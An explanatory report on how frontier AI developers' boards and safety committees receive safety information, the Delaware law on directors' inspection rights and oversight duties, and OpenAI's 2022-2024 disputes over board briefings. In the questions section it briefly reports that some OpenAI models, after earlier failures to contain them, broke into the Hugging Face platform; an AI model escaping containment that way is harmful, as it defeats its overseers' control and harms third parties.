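# How boards of frontier AI developers oversee their safety committees, and what directors get to know

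## The boards, committees and staff groups involved

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, that trains AI models at or near the limit of what such models can do. Before releasing a new model, the company tests whether the model could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack with little human help. Executives then usually decide whether the safeguards are good enough, with advice from a small group of senior staff. The company's directors have the final legal responsibility, but most of them learn about the test results indirectly. What they know about a release depends on who writes the reports they receive and what else they may request.

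### Boards and their committees

A board of directors appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and oversees management. It acts for the stockholders or, in a nonprofit, for the organisation's stated purpose. The full board is all the directors together. Many are outside directors, who are neither employees nor managers of the company. They usually have other jobs and meet a few times a year. Between meetings, they rely on what management sends them and the answers to any questions they think to ask.

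OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must consider more than stockholders' interests. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing a company makes before it sells shares to the public, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its public purpose, which is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees with no financial stake, elects a majority of Anthropic's directors.

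OpenAI has two boards, one for the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and one for the company, OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation appoints the company's directors. The same people sit on both boards, except for Zico Kolter, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. Kolter, a machine learning professor, sits only on the Foundation's board and chairs its safety committee.

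Boards set up committees because a dozen part-time directors can't all read everything. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require the board of its public benefit corporation (PBC) to have committees for audit and risk, for pay, and for nominations and governance. On an audit committee, three or four directors go through the accounts, question the auditors and report back to the rest of the board. A board safety committee does the same kind of work on dangerous AI capabilities. Directors who don't sit on it (non-member directors) remain responsible for the company and keep a legal right to see its papers, within limits set by Delaware courts.

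### Directors' committees and staff groups

OpenAI has two safety bodies with similar names but different roles. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a board safety committee made up of directors. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is a management safety group made up of senior staff. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes both roles. This is the company's safety framework, its published policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and what must happen when they arise.

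The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms. The SAG makes recommendations, which the chief executive may reject, and the chief executive may also decide without consulting the group. OpenAI states that the SAG cannot "filibuster". The SSC does not report to the chief executive and can withhold its approval. OpenAI (2025) says the SSC can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. The staff on the SAG see far more of the evidence than the directors on the SSC do, but they work for the chief executive, whom they advise.

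OpenAI's SSC, set up to examine the company's safety processes, at first included an executive who decides on releases. When OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, its members were chief executive Sam Altman, three other directors and five technical and policy staff, among them the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security (OpenAI, 2024). That September OpenAI turned the SSC into an independent oversight committee of four: Kolter, Adam D'Angelo (chief executive of Quora), retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

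The names of other bodies can also be misleading. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) mentions a "Deployment Safety Board", a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft that reviewed certain launches. It was not a board of directors. Anthropic's safety and risk committee is a board committee. According to a Reuters story in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its two members in October 2026 were Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell.

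### One release, from test results to the full board

The best-documented route from a test to a board is in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second policy written to meet Californian and European rules, still referred readers to it for the details of deployment decisions. The route may have changed since. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version of the Preparedness Framework was on the way. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, keeps both groups in the process but says that staff may review their determinations with the SAG, which is looser than the 2025 wording.

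When OpenAI wants to release a new model, staff run automated tests, each with a preset score that would suggest a dangerous level of capability. They collect the results in a Capabilities Report, together with any "noteworthy observations" on how to interpret them. If the model needs safeguards, they also compile a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the remaining risk. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

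The people who ran the tests make the first omissions here, when they decide which oddities are noteworthy. Nobody further up will know the material as well as they do. OpenAI does not specify in its 2025 framework who writes the reports. In its first framework, of December 2023, it gave the job of reporting to the SAG to its preparedness team. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded that team in July 2026, but OpenAI replied that the team remains. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts the dispute. The SAG is well placed to see the original material, since its remit covers the reports and "all other relevant materials", and it can order deeper tests or seek an outside expert's opinion.

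The SAG then writes its recommendation to the chief executive, with reasons. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence on the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones. The SAG's chair makes any final decisions for the group. The framework has no provision for a dissenting opinion, so the chief executive, who appointed all the members, may not see a member's objections without asking for them.

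The chief executive or a designated deputy decides whether to release the model and accepts any remaining risk. The Frontier Governance Framework also requires the company to document why that risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions the justification would no longer hold. This document, which management writes, might be the most useful one in the process for a director.

Company leadership briefs the board committee, the SSC, on the safety evaluations for major releases. Leadership chooses what goes into the briefing, although the committee is there to oversee leadership's decision. Under the Preparedness Framework, the SSC may also review decisions and require reports and information "from OpenAI Leadership", but the framework does not mention a direct line from the committee to the SAG or to the testers. Not For Private Gain quotes Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman*,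 Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI, that the committee had many times "asked for more data prior to final review". This is one member's account, but it suggests that the committee uses its power to require information and gets its briefing before the release.

The last handover, from the SSC to the full board, is the least documented. The board "may reverse a decision" or order a different course. The framework does not specify what the committee tells the other directors, in what form or how often. OpenAI has not published the written consent in which the Foundation's board defined the committee's authority. On most boards, a committee chair reports orally and the minutes record the gist. If OpenAI's board works that way, directors outside the committee hear an account of a briefing that was based on a recommendation, which was itself based on a report about the tests.

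Under the 2023 framework, the SAG was to send its recommendations to the board as well as to Altman, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore. Directors would have received the staff's view directly and could have compared it with what the chief executive told them. Under the 2025 version, all SAG recommendations go to leadership.

### Why the groups are small

The most obvious reason for a board to use a safety committee is expertise. Few directors can judge whether a test of biological knowledge was sound, and the SSC's four members in September 2024 included one machine learning researcher. A committee of four can also meet on a day's notice when a launch date moves or a new danger appears, which a full board often can't do.

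The case for secrecy is stronger here than in most industries, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen is partly a set of instructions. Outside directors also have other business interests. David Vélez and Robin Vince, two recent additions to OpenAI's boards, run companies that are OpenAI customers, and a developer may not want every customer to know what an unreleased model can do. But under the Preparedness Framework, any employee may request a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, so it is hard to see why a director should get less.

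Legal privilege, the rule that keeps confidential communications between lawyer and client out of court, also gives companies a reason to limit who receives sensitive papers. The more people have a lawyer's memo about an incident, the more likely it is that someone will pass it on and the company will lose the protection. This seems a weak reason under corporate law to keep papers from fellow directors, because the board normally acts for the client and its members share in the advice. The reason is stronger when a director and the company have become opponents.

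Directors who are not on the safety committee can overrule a release decision, but they depend on a summary to learn that there is anything to overrule. The committee has a milder form of the same problem. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. A committee without its own staff has to rely on management even to know which questions to ask.

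### An illustration: three handovers and a second channel

Some invented numbers give a feel for the size of this cost. Nobody should read them as estimates for any company.

An engineer has a concern about a model. It must pass three handovers to reach the full board: from the staff group to the chief executive, from the chief executive to the board committee, and from the committee to the other directors. At each handover the concern makes it into the next account with probability 0.8. The chance that it gets all the way is

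0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512,

or about 0.51. Each person in the chain passes on four concerns out of five, and the board still misses almost half.

If the board also has a second channel, such as an internal auditor who reports straight to directors, and that channel works half the time, the board stays ignorant only if both channels fail. The probability of that is 0.488 × 0.5 = 0.244, so the chance that the board hears of the concern rises to about 0.76. Improving every handover in the first channel from 0.8 to 0.9 instead would raise the chance to only 0.73.

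The calculation assumes that success at one handover doesn't change the odds at the next, and that failure in one channel doesn't make failure in the other more likely. The second assumption fails when both channels run through the same executive. Suppose the executive passes the concern on with probability 0.8 and otherwise stops it in both channels, while each channel's overall success rate stays the same. When the executive passes it on, the first channel delivers it with probability 0.64 and the second with probability 0.625, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.36 × 0.375 = 0.865. Multiplying by 0.8 gives an overall probability of 0.69, compared with 0.76 if the channels were independent. Adding more channels through the same executive cannot raise this probability above 0.8.

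The board is much less likely to hear a concern if the executive wants the release and the concern tells against it. If the executive passes on such a concern one time in five, two channels that both run through the executive deliver it with probability 0.17. If the second channel bypasses the executive, the probability rises to 0.56. A separate channel is therefore most valuable when the executive has a motive to withhold the concern, and an organisation chart showing two channels to the board means little unless one knows who each channel runs through.

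### Five questions for every company

The same five questions apply to each developer, whatever it calls its groups.

1. Who sits in the group? It matters whether members are directors or staff, and who can remove them. Sometimes even the names are missing: when the 2025 Preparedness Framework appeared, Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* pointed out that OpenAI had not identified the SAG's members in it.

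2. Who writes its papers? A committee with its own staff or advisers can test what management tells it. One that receives only management's briefing mostly cannot.

3. What triggers a report? A reporting trigger is an event or date that obliges someone to inform the committee or the board. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, material changes to the policy itself must go to the SSC. For a safety incident, the published procedure is to notify "appropriate internal teams", with no mention of directors. OpenAI's full incident plan may go further.

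4. What may non-member directors see? Some may have an information right, an entitlement to receive particular documents or attend particular meetings. Others may have to ask, and a director can only ask for a paper whose existence is known.

5. What can outsiders check? Developers publish test results with major models, and OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise its own. Briefings to directors are harder to trace. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain could not tell whether anyone had informed the SSC of earlier failures to contain OpenAI's models, before some of those models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face that July.

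## What Delaware law lets directors see and requires them to monitor

The law of the state where a company is incorporated governs the relationships among its directors, officers and stockholders, wherever its offices are. Most frontier developers are incorporated in Delaware. OpenAI Group PBC and Anthropic are Delaware public benefit corporations, and the OpenAI Foundation is a Delaware nonprofit corporation without stock. Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta listed Delaware as their state of incorporation in their annual reports for 2024. xAI is an exception because Elon Musk incorporated it in Nevada. Delaware's Court of Chancery hears disputes over the rights and duties of directors of Delaware corporations. Each case is decided by a judge, called a chancellor or vice chancellor, without a jury.

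A Delaware director has a right to see almost anything in the company's files. The duty to look at them is much weaker, and courts enforce it only when directors have neglected it more or less knowingly.

### Delegation, reliance and inspection

Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board manages the company's business or directs those who do. Subsection (c) lets the board give nearly all its powers to a committee of one or more directors. A board could therefore give a single director the power to hold back a model release. A committee can't change the bylaws or approve matters that the statute reserves for a stockholder vote, such as most mergers. Only directors may sit on such a committee, so OpenAI's first SSC, with five staff among its nine members, could advise the board but not exercise its powers, unless the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation provided otherwise.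 The subsection has no rule on what a committee must tell the other directors.

Subsection (e) protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and on reports from officers, employees or board committees. A director who isn't on the safety committee can normally accept its summary without risking liability. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018) notes that Delaware, unlike Australia, doesn't require directors to make their own inquiries into an expert's report. The protection doesn't cover blind reliance, a limit that goes back to *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), in which directors approved the sale of their company after a short oral presentation. In practice, a director still has little legal reason to ask for the report behind the summary.

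Section 220(d) gives every director a right to examine the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the director's role. If the company refuses, it has to prove that the purpose is improper. Duane Morris' *Director Access to Corporate Books and Records* describes a 2019 ruling in favor of John Schnatter, the founder of Papa John's, in which the court called these rights "virtually unfettered".

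Directors' inspection rights have limits. They cover "books and records", which is narrower than the exchange of documents in an ordinary lawsuit. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains Director Right To Information* concludes from *Chammas v. NavLink* (2016) that directors should request only what they need, because a demand for "all communications" may include everyday exchanges that don't qualify. A report on a model's capabilities is plainly a company record, but two testers' chat messages about whether one odd result was a fluke might not be. The right also ends when a director leaves the board. In *King v. DAG* (2012), which Morris James' *Books and Records* summarises, a former director could no longer inspect anything, so a director who resigns in protest over missing information gives up the best legal means of getting it.

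### When a board may withhold material from its own director

Jason Kalisman was a director of Morgans Hotel Group, a founder of its largest stockholder, and a member of a special committee considering the company's options. In March 2013 his firm announced that it would nominate its own candidates for the board. The other directors then prepared a refinancing with an investment firm that one of them controlled, and when Kalisman asked, he was told that nothing was under way. The day before the board voted on the deal, the company's lawyers sent him eleven documents totaling 385 pages. The next afternoon the committee formed a subcommittee without him, and the board approved the deal against his vote. When he sued, the directors argued that attorney-client privilege let them withhold the lawyers' papers from him.

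In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), Vice Chancellor Laster relied on older cases to rule for Kalisman on all information up to the day of the vote. *Henshaw v. American Cement* (1969) based a director's right to information on the duty to protect the company, which a director can't meet without it. *Moore Business Forms v. Cordant* (1996) held that a company can't use privilege to deny a director the legal advice its board received during that director's term, because the directors are joint clients of the board's lawyers. Under *Hall v. Search Capital* (1996), a company can't choose which directors get which information, and under *Intrieri v. Avatex* (1998), each director is entitled to whatever the others receive.

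Laster recognised three situations in which a board may nevertheless keep privileged material from a director.

- The parties may have agreed on limits beforehand. Courts have not settled how far a director can sign away the means of doing the job.
- The board may openly appoint a special committee, with the excluded director's knowledge. That committee can hire its own lawyers and keep their advice to itself, at least as far as its current work requires.
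- The director and the company may have become opponents, so that the director can no longer reasonably expect to be a client of the board's lawyers.

The Morgans directors lost part of the third exception because they had acted in secret. They had probably been at odds with Kalisman since his firm's announcement, but Laster refused to count any opposition before they acted openly. He also rejected the argument that Kalisman might leak information. A company that merely fears misuse has to hand over the papers and sue later if the misuse happens, though concrete evidence might change that. In *Schoon v. Troy* (2006), the court found an improper purpose where a director represented a stockholder trying to sell its shares and stood to earn a percentage of the price.

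Executives have less power than the board to keep information from a director. In a 2020 dispute at the office-rental company WeWork, Chancellor Bouchard ruled that management could not, on its own, withhold the company's privileged information from a director. No Delaware court had decided that question before. If a chief executive told the lawyers to leave one director off the distribution list, that director could object that only the board, or a properly formed committee, may do that.

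### A request for the safety committee's papers

The special-committee exception seems unlikely to let an AI company withhold a safety committee's pre-release briefing from a director who isn't on the committee, even if the board set up the committee openly. The exception covers a committee's dealings with its own lawyers, and Laster's examples were an internal investigation and the negotiation of a deal in which someone on the board has a personal interest. Test results on biological knowledge are not legal advice, and an outside director usually has no opposing interest in them. National Law Review's *Delaware Chancery Reiterates Directors’ Right to Access Corporation Information* describes a later decision that kept to the same narrow scope. The court gave a director allied with the controlling stockholder most of what he had asked for, but not the communications between a special committee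 and its counsel.

If the committee were investigating management, the exception would let it keep its lawyers' advice from a chief executive who also sat on the board. Another ground for withholding advice, that a director has become the company's opponent, is harder to establish. Suing the company would probably be enough, but voting against three releases in a row would not.

The company's best defence would be for new directors to agree on appointment that only committee members see the details of how a model helped with a pathogen. No court seems to have tested such an agreement for safety information, and a director could argue that it prevents the board from doing its job. A judge might instead allow the inspection with conditions, as section 220(d) permits, such as requiring the director to read the papers on the premises without taking copies.

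So the director should usually win, but Laster expressly left open how often a special committee must update the other directors while it works, and how much it may still withhold from them once it has finished. Kalisman served his document requests on 3 April and got a ruling on 17 April, which is fast for a court but may be too slow to affect a release. The right therefore helps most with papers from past releases, or as a threat that gets the documents without a lawsuit.

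At OpenAI, the SSC belongs to the Foundation's board, so a director would have to request the committee's papers as a director of the Foundation, but the company's own test files as a director of OpenAI Group. Nearly all the directors hold both positions.

### Observers

A board observer has no rights under section 220(d). The contract that created the seat determines what the observer may read or attend, and these contracts often let the company exclude the observer to protect privilege or avoid a conflict of interest.

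The main appellate decision on the observer's position is *Obasi v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals* (2019), from the Third Circuit, a federal court. The firm that placed Tibet's shares with the public had the right to appoint two non-voting observers. After the share price collapsed, investors sued the observers under a federal securities law that makes directors, and people who perform similar functions, liable for misleading offering documents. The court held that the observers did not perform similar functions because they couldn't vote, stockholders couldn't remove them, and their loyalty was to the firm that appointed them.

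*Obasi* interprets one liability provision of securities law, so it doesn't settle every question about observers. But its reasoning fits the Delaware cases, which tie directors' access to their duties. Someone without those duties has no similar claim to the papers and must negotiate for each entitlement. Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, is both a director of the Foundation and an observer on the company's board.

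### The duty of oversight, from Caremark to Boeing

The duty to monitor comes from a 1996 Chancery opinion about Caremark, a health-care company whose employees had paid doctors for referrals. The court wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure a reporting system exists. *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) gave the duty its present form. Directors breach it if they utterly fail to set up any system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to watch it. Both are breaches of loyalty, so directors can be made to pay damages even if the company's charter protects them from paying for carelessness, as most charters do.

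For two decades stockholders almost never got past the first stage of such a case. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made it easier when the danger is central to the business. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its board had no food safety committee or regular time to discuss the subject, and managers had kept alarming test results from the directors. Blue Bell replied that it had followed food regulations and that managers reported on operations at every meeting. The Delaware Supreme Court did not accept this as a substitute for a board-level system for monitoring food safety. Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight* recounts that food safety was "mission critical" for the company.

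Boeing's board had a similar gap before two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), before the first crash no board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety, the audit committee dealt mainly with financial risk, and safety was not a regular item on the board's agenda. No rule required management to bring safety problems to the directors. Management sent them occasional reports when it chose to, and warnings that had reached managers did not reach the board.

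A claim that directors have harmed their company belongs to the company, and its board normally decides whether to sue. A stockholder can sue on the company's behalf, in what is called a derivative suit, without first asking the board only if asking would be futile. One way to show futility is to plead specific facts suggesting that at least half the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. According to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, the plaintiffs pleaded such facts about a majority of Boeing's board.

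The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) reports that the claim against Boeing's board survived on both forms of the duty, for failing to set up safety oversight before the first crash and for ignoring warning signs between the first crash and the second. The directors had treated the first crash largely as a matter of publicity and litigation. The court also inferred that they knew their oversight was inadequate, partly because the board's own records contradicted public claims about their monitoring.

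The parties settled in November 2021, before trial, so no court found the directors liable. The court approved the settlement in March 2022, and Boeing received $237.5 million. Boeing also created an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors, had a new internal safety organisation report to it, and wrote reporting requirements for management. It promised to have at least three directors with relevant expertise and separated the posts of chief executive and chair. An AI company with a safety committee, a standing agenda item and written reporting triggers already has most of what Boeing's board lacked, so this kind of suit is much harder to bring against it.

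### What happened when Boeing had a committee

In January 2024 a panel blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet because workers had not replaced four bolts. Stockholders sued again, but Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn, who had let the first case proceed, dismissed this one. Zurn (2026) found in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* that the board had discussed safety at every meeting. Its safety committee had met at least 23 times in about two and a half years and was supposed to be told of serious incidents within a day, or as soon as reasonably practicable.

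The stockholders cited 95 pages of reports that the board and its committees had received as evidence of ignored warnings. The judge saw the reports as evidence that the reporting system was working. To count as a red flag, a warning must show that the company is breaking the law or heading for a disaster, so clearly that ignoring it implies conscious disregard of duty. It must also concern the kind of misconduct that later caused the harm. Directors who tried to do their duty but did it badly aren't liable, even if they were careless or grossly negligent, which in Delaware company law means something close to reckless.

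For years Boeing's reports mentioned workers who had wrongly certified manufacturing steps as complete, and Boeing conceded in its 2023 report that its efforts had not yet brought meaningful improvement. Zurn still treated this as a problem that management was working on rather than one that required the board to act. On this reasoning, repeated reports that a model's safeguards remain weak would do more to protect an AI company's directors than to expose them to liability, if each came with a plan. Boeing's directors also read in another report that the aviation regulator had sent investigation letters and compliance notices. The plaintiffs could not show that the directors knew what these were about, so the notices did not count as red flags on record-keeping, which makes it hard to sue directors who see that a regulator has written and don't ask why.

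Zurn also separates legal risk from business risk. Directors may not let the company break the law, but they have wide discretion over which lawful risks to accept. She cites *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), which arose from the hacking of the software company SolarWinds. The court held that how much effort a company makes to prevent outsiders from committing crimes against it is a business decision when no statute or regulation applies. No Delaware court had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, though the judge in *Bingle* could imagine an extreme case that would justify it.

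The distinction between breaking the law and taking a business risk may decide whether directors' duty to monitor has much force in AI. Aircraft makers and food producers work under detailed safety regulation, so a danger to the public usually also involves a possible violation of law. An AI company's limits on dangerous capabilities began as voluntary policy. If a board knowingly accepts a high risk that strangers will misuse a model, and no rule forbids the release, a Delaware court would probably treat the decision as a business judgement. Statutes in California and the EU now turn parts of these policies into legal duties, so the stricter part of the doctrine applies to those parts.

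The small size of safety committees gives directors another defence. If a board has nine members and only the three on its safety committee saw the warnings, a suit over ignored warnings could threaten those three at most. The other six could decide impartially whether the company should sue, so the court would dismiss the stockholder's case. More directors would be exposed if the board kept all its members equally well informed. This defence doesn't work against claims that the whole board failed to set up any monitoring system, but a working committee is usually a good answer to those.

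### Officers' duty to report upward

In January 2023, Laster held that officers also owe a duty of oversight. McDonald's stockholders had sued the company's former head of human resources, David Fairhurst, over a culture of sexual harassment. Officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information within their area and report red flags to more senior officers or the board. For most officers, the duty is roughly limited to their own department, although a sufficiently serious warning from elsewhere may still require a report. A chief executive's duty covers the whole company. In March, Laster dismissed the claim against the directors because they had responded to the warnings that reached them.

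A head of safety who counts as an officer would therefore breach a duty by knowingly failing to report evidence of serious danger. It is less clear whether a senior researcher or a member of a management safety group counts as an officer, since titles at AI companies vary and many of these people hold no corporate office.

Enforcement is harder still, because the claim against an officer also belongs to the company. When an officer hides something from directors, it is mostly up to those directors to sue once they find out. In the first Boeing case, the court dismissed the claims against executives but let the suit against the directors proceed, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing Board to Face Investors’ Suit Over 737 Max Crashes* (2021). In the second case, thirteen officers were defendants, and they avoided liability along with the board.

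### Who can sue over a nonprofit or a public benefit corporation

The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit with no stockholders, so nobody can bring a stockholder's derivative suit against its directors. Section 141 still applies to the Foundation except where its certificate provides otherwise, and its directors owe duties much like those of company directors. The Delaware attorney general can enforce those duties for the public, and a fellow director may also be able to sue. Users, employees and people harmed by a model generally cannot sue for a breach of directors' duties, though they may have other claims.

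Any stockholder in a PBC may try to bring the ordinary oversight claim on the company's behalf. To enforce the special duty to balance profit against the public purpose, section 367 requires plaintiffs who together own at least 2 percent of the company's shares, or $2 billion of stock in a company worth $100 billion. If the shares trade on a national exchange, stock worth $2 million is enough, so a listing by Anthropic would open this kind of claim to many more investors. These provisions give no claim to people outside the company whom the public purpose is meant to help.

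The OpenAI Foundation owns stock in OpenAI Group and could meet either threshold, but most of its directors would have to authorise a suit against themselves.

### What stockholders can obtain

Stockholders normally use section 220 to collect evidence before suing. Their right to inspect records is much narrower than a director's, and Delaware narrowed it further with SB 21. Faegre Drinker's *The Corporate Guide Stockholders Demanding Corporate Records* dates the change to 25 March 2025 and says it applies to earlier events, except in certain pending proceedings. The old statute didn't define "books and records", and judges sometimes ordered companies to produce emails when formal records were sparse. According to the official synopsis on Delaware Litigation, the amended section defines what a stockholder may demand and sets conditions for the request.

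The list includes the minutes of board and committee meetings and the materials directors received in connection with actions they took. It leaves out ordinary emails and messages. If a company has no minutes, a court can order the closest equivalent. It can order further records only if the stockholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that those records are necessary. Because the list ties materials to actions, a company could argue that it excludes the papers from a safety briefing if the committee let a release go ahead without voting. If that argument succeeded, the stockholder would get only the minutes.

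Stockholders in OpenAI Group may not be able to inspect even the SSC's minutes. The minutes are records of the Foundation, the nonprofit above OpenAI Group, and stockholders have no obvious right to inspect its records.

Companies had reason to write careful minutes well before the amendment. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) advised boards to document their safety oversight in a form they could later give to stockholders. Boeing had many documents to hand over by the time of the second suit, and Zurn read them alongside the complaint to check whether the plaintiffs had described them fairly. SB 21 puts that practice into the statute, so a company with well-kept records can end a case before any witness testifies. The records can also help stockholders. If a director who isn't on the safety committee asks for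 a test report, doesn't get it and has the refusal recorded in the minutes, a stockholder may later obtain that record.

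## OpenAI, 2022 to 2024: what directors were told about safety reviews

OpenAI's outside directors had a broad right under Delaware law to inspect records when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. By their own accounts, though, they learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and one of them heard of a breach of the release procedure in an informal conversation. In those years the nonprofit's board also governed the company beneath it. Three of its members also ran the company: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. When former directors complain that "the board" didn't know something, they mean the outside directors.

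Much of the evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*. A magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about Altman's brief dismissal in 2023 (Eslinger, *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit*, 2025). At the trial in Oakland in spring 2026, jurors heard from two former outside directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley (Fortune, 2026). The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026). The verdict doesn't settle what Altman told his directors, because the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers warned the lawyers that "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

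### The Deployment Safety Board

The disputed reviews were those of the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, built OpenAI's models into products such as the Bing search engine. In a statement for the UK government's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) said the two companies had set up the DSB's procedures in 2021, before any regulation required them. A model that crossed an agreed capability threshold had to go through a review before its first release or before it went into a product.

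Staff prepared a detailed file for each review. It recorded how they had looked for, measured and reduced risks, including through adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave. GPT-4 was among the models reviewed this way. Microsoft then ran its own review of each product.

Microsoft didn't say who sat on the DSB, how many members each company appointed, or what happened if the two companies disagreed. It also didn't mention any report to OpenAI's directors. The former directors describe hearing about the DSB's decisions from Altman or by chance, which suggests that they got no regular report. Each review left a file, so a rule that directors receive a copy of every decision would have added almost no work.

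### ChatGPT, November 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University who joined the board in 2021, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." Hetzner reported the remark in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (2024). OpenAI did not respond to Hetzner's request for comment.

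Shivon Zilis, another former director, gave an account at the trial similar to Toner's two years earlier. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis is not a neutral witness against OpenAI, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children.

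Bret Taylor and Larry Summers replied to the former directors in *The Economist* in May 2024. Taylor had become OpenAI's chair after Altman's dismissal, and Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, had joined the board with him. They wrote that nobody had thought of ChatGPT as a major release. OpenAI released it as a research project to learn how useful its models were in conversation, and the underlying model, GPT-3.5, had already been available for more than eight months. *The Atlantic*'s reporting supports them. Many employees, including some in safety roles, didn't notice the launch, and the highest guess in an office betting pool was 100,000 users in the first week.

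This is a decent answer to the charge of concealment, but a weaker defence of how OpenAI informed its board. It leaves the chief executive to decide which releases are worth mentioning, and here he judged badly.

Directors could hear of a release in advance, by email, when Altman thought it important enough. On 1 October 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, he wrote to the board that OpenAI wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and to do it before a competitor did. He promised more discussion at the next board meeting. The email was an exhibit in the trial, and Simon Willison, a software developer, published it.

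### Three changes to GPT-4

The next accusation is more serious because it concerns a false statement, not just silence. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from a book by Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter. According to Hagey, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and later learned that it had approved only one.

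Hagey relied on unsworn accounts from insiders. The *Journal* published the excerpt in March 2025, and OpenAI asked the court to keep it out of the trial. Gonzalez Rogers ruled in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that the article was hearsay and excluded the parts of McCauley's deposition that quoted it. The ruling leaves open whether the story is true.

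Toner made the broader charge herself on the podcast. According to Silicon UK, she said Altman had "on multiple occasions" given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, making it "basically impossible" for them to know how well those processes worked. Taylor replied that he was disappointed she was revisiting these issues, and cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had found that Altman was not dismissed over product safety concerns. His reply came before Hagey's details appeared, and it doesn't establish whether Altman had described the DSB's decisions correctly.

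Altman may have made an honest mistake, either misunderstanding what the DSB had decided or counting an expected approval as already given. Toner told the podcast that Altman always had an innocuous-sounding explanation for such episodes, and that after years of this the directors who dismissed him no longer believed him.

If Hagey's account is right, Toner's request worked as a director's request should, because it led her to evidence that contradicted Altman's summary. But Delaware law put no pressure on her to make it, and she could have accepted his word with little risk to herself.

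### The GPT-4 test in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of Bing on users in India. It ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released and the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) had not yet approved. Warren and Trahan, two members of the US Congress, raised the test in a 2024 letter to Altman, citing *The New York Times*.

Madhyamam, an Indian newspaper, citing a later *New Yorker* investigation, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test, that Microsoft went ahead anyway, and that McCauley heard about it informally after a board meeting in which Altman hadn't mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the incident had been "kind of completely ignored". These are statements to journalists, not sworn testimony. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* counts the test among the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal.

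A Microsoft spokesman, Frank Shaw, first told *The New York Times* that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4, but the company later admitted that they had. The newspaper Madhyamam dates the admission to after the *New Yorker* investigation of 2026, which is probably wrong, because Warren and Trahan had already described the reversal in their letter.

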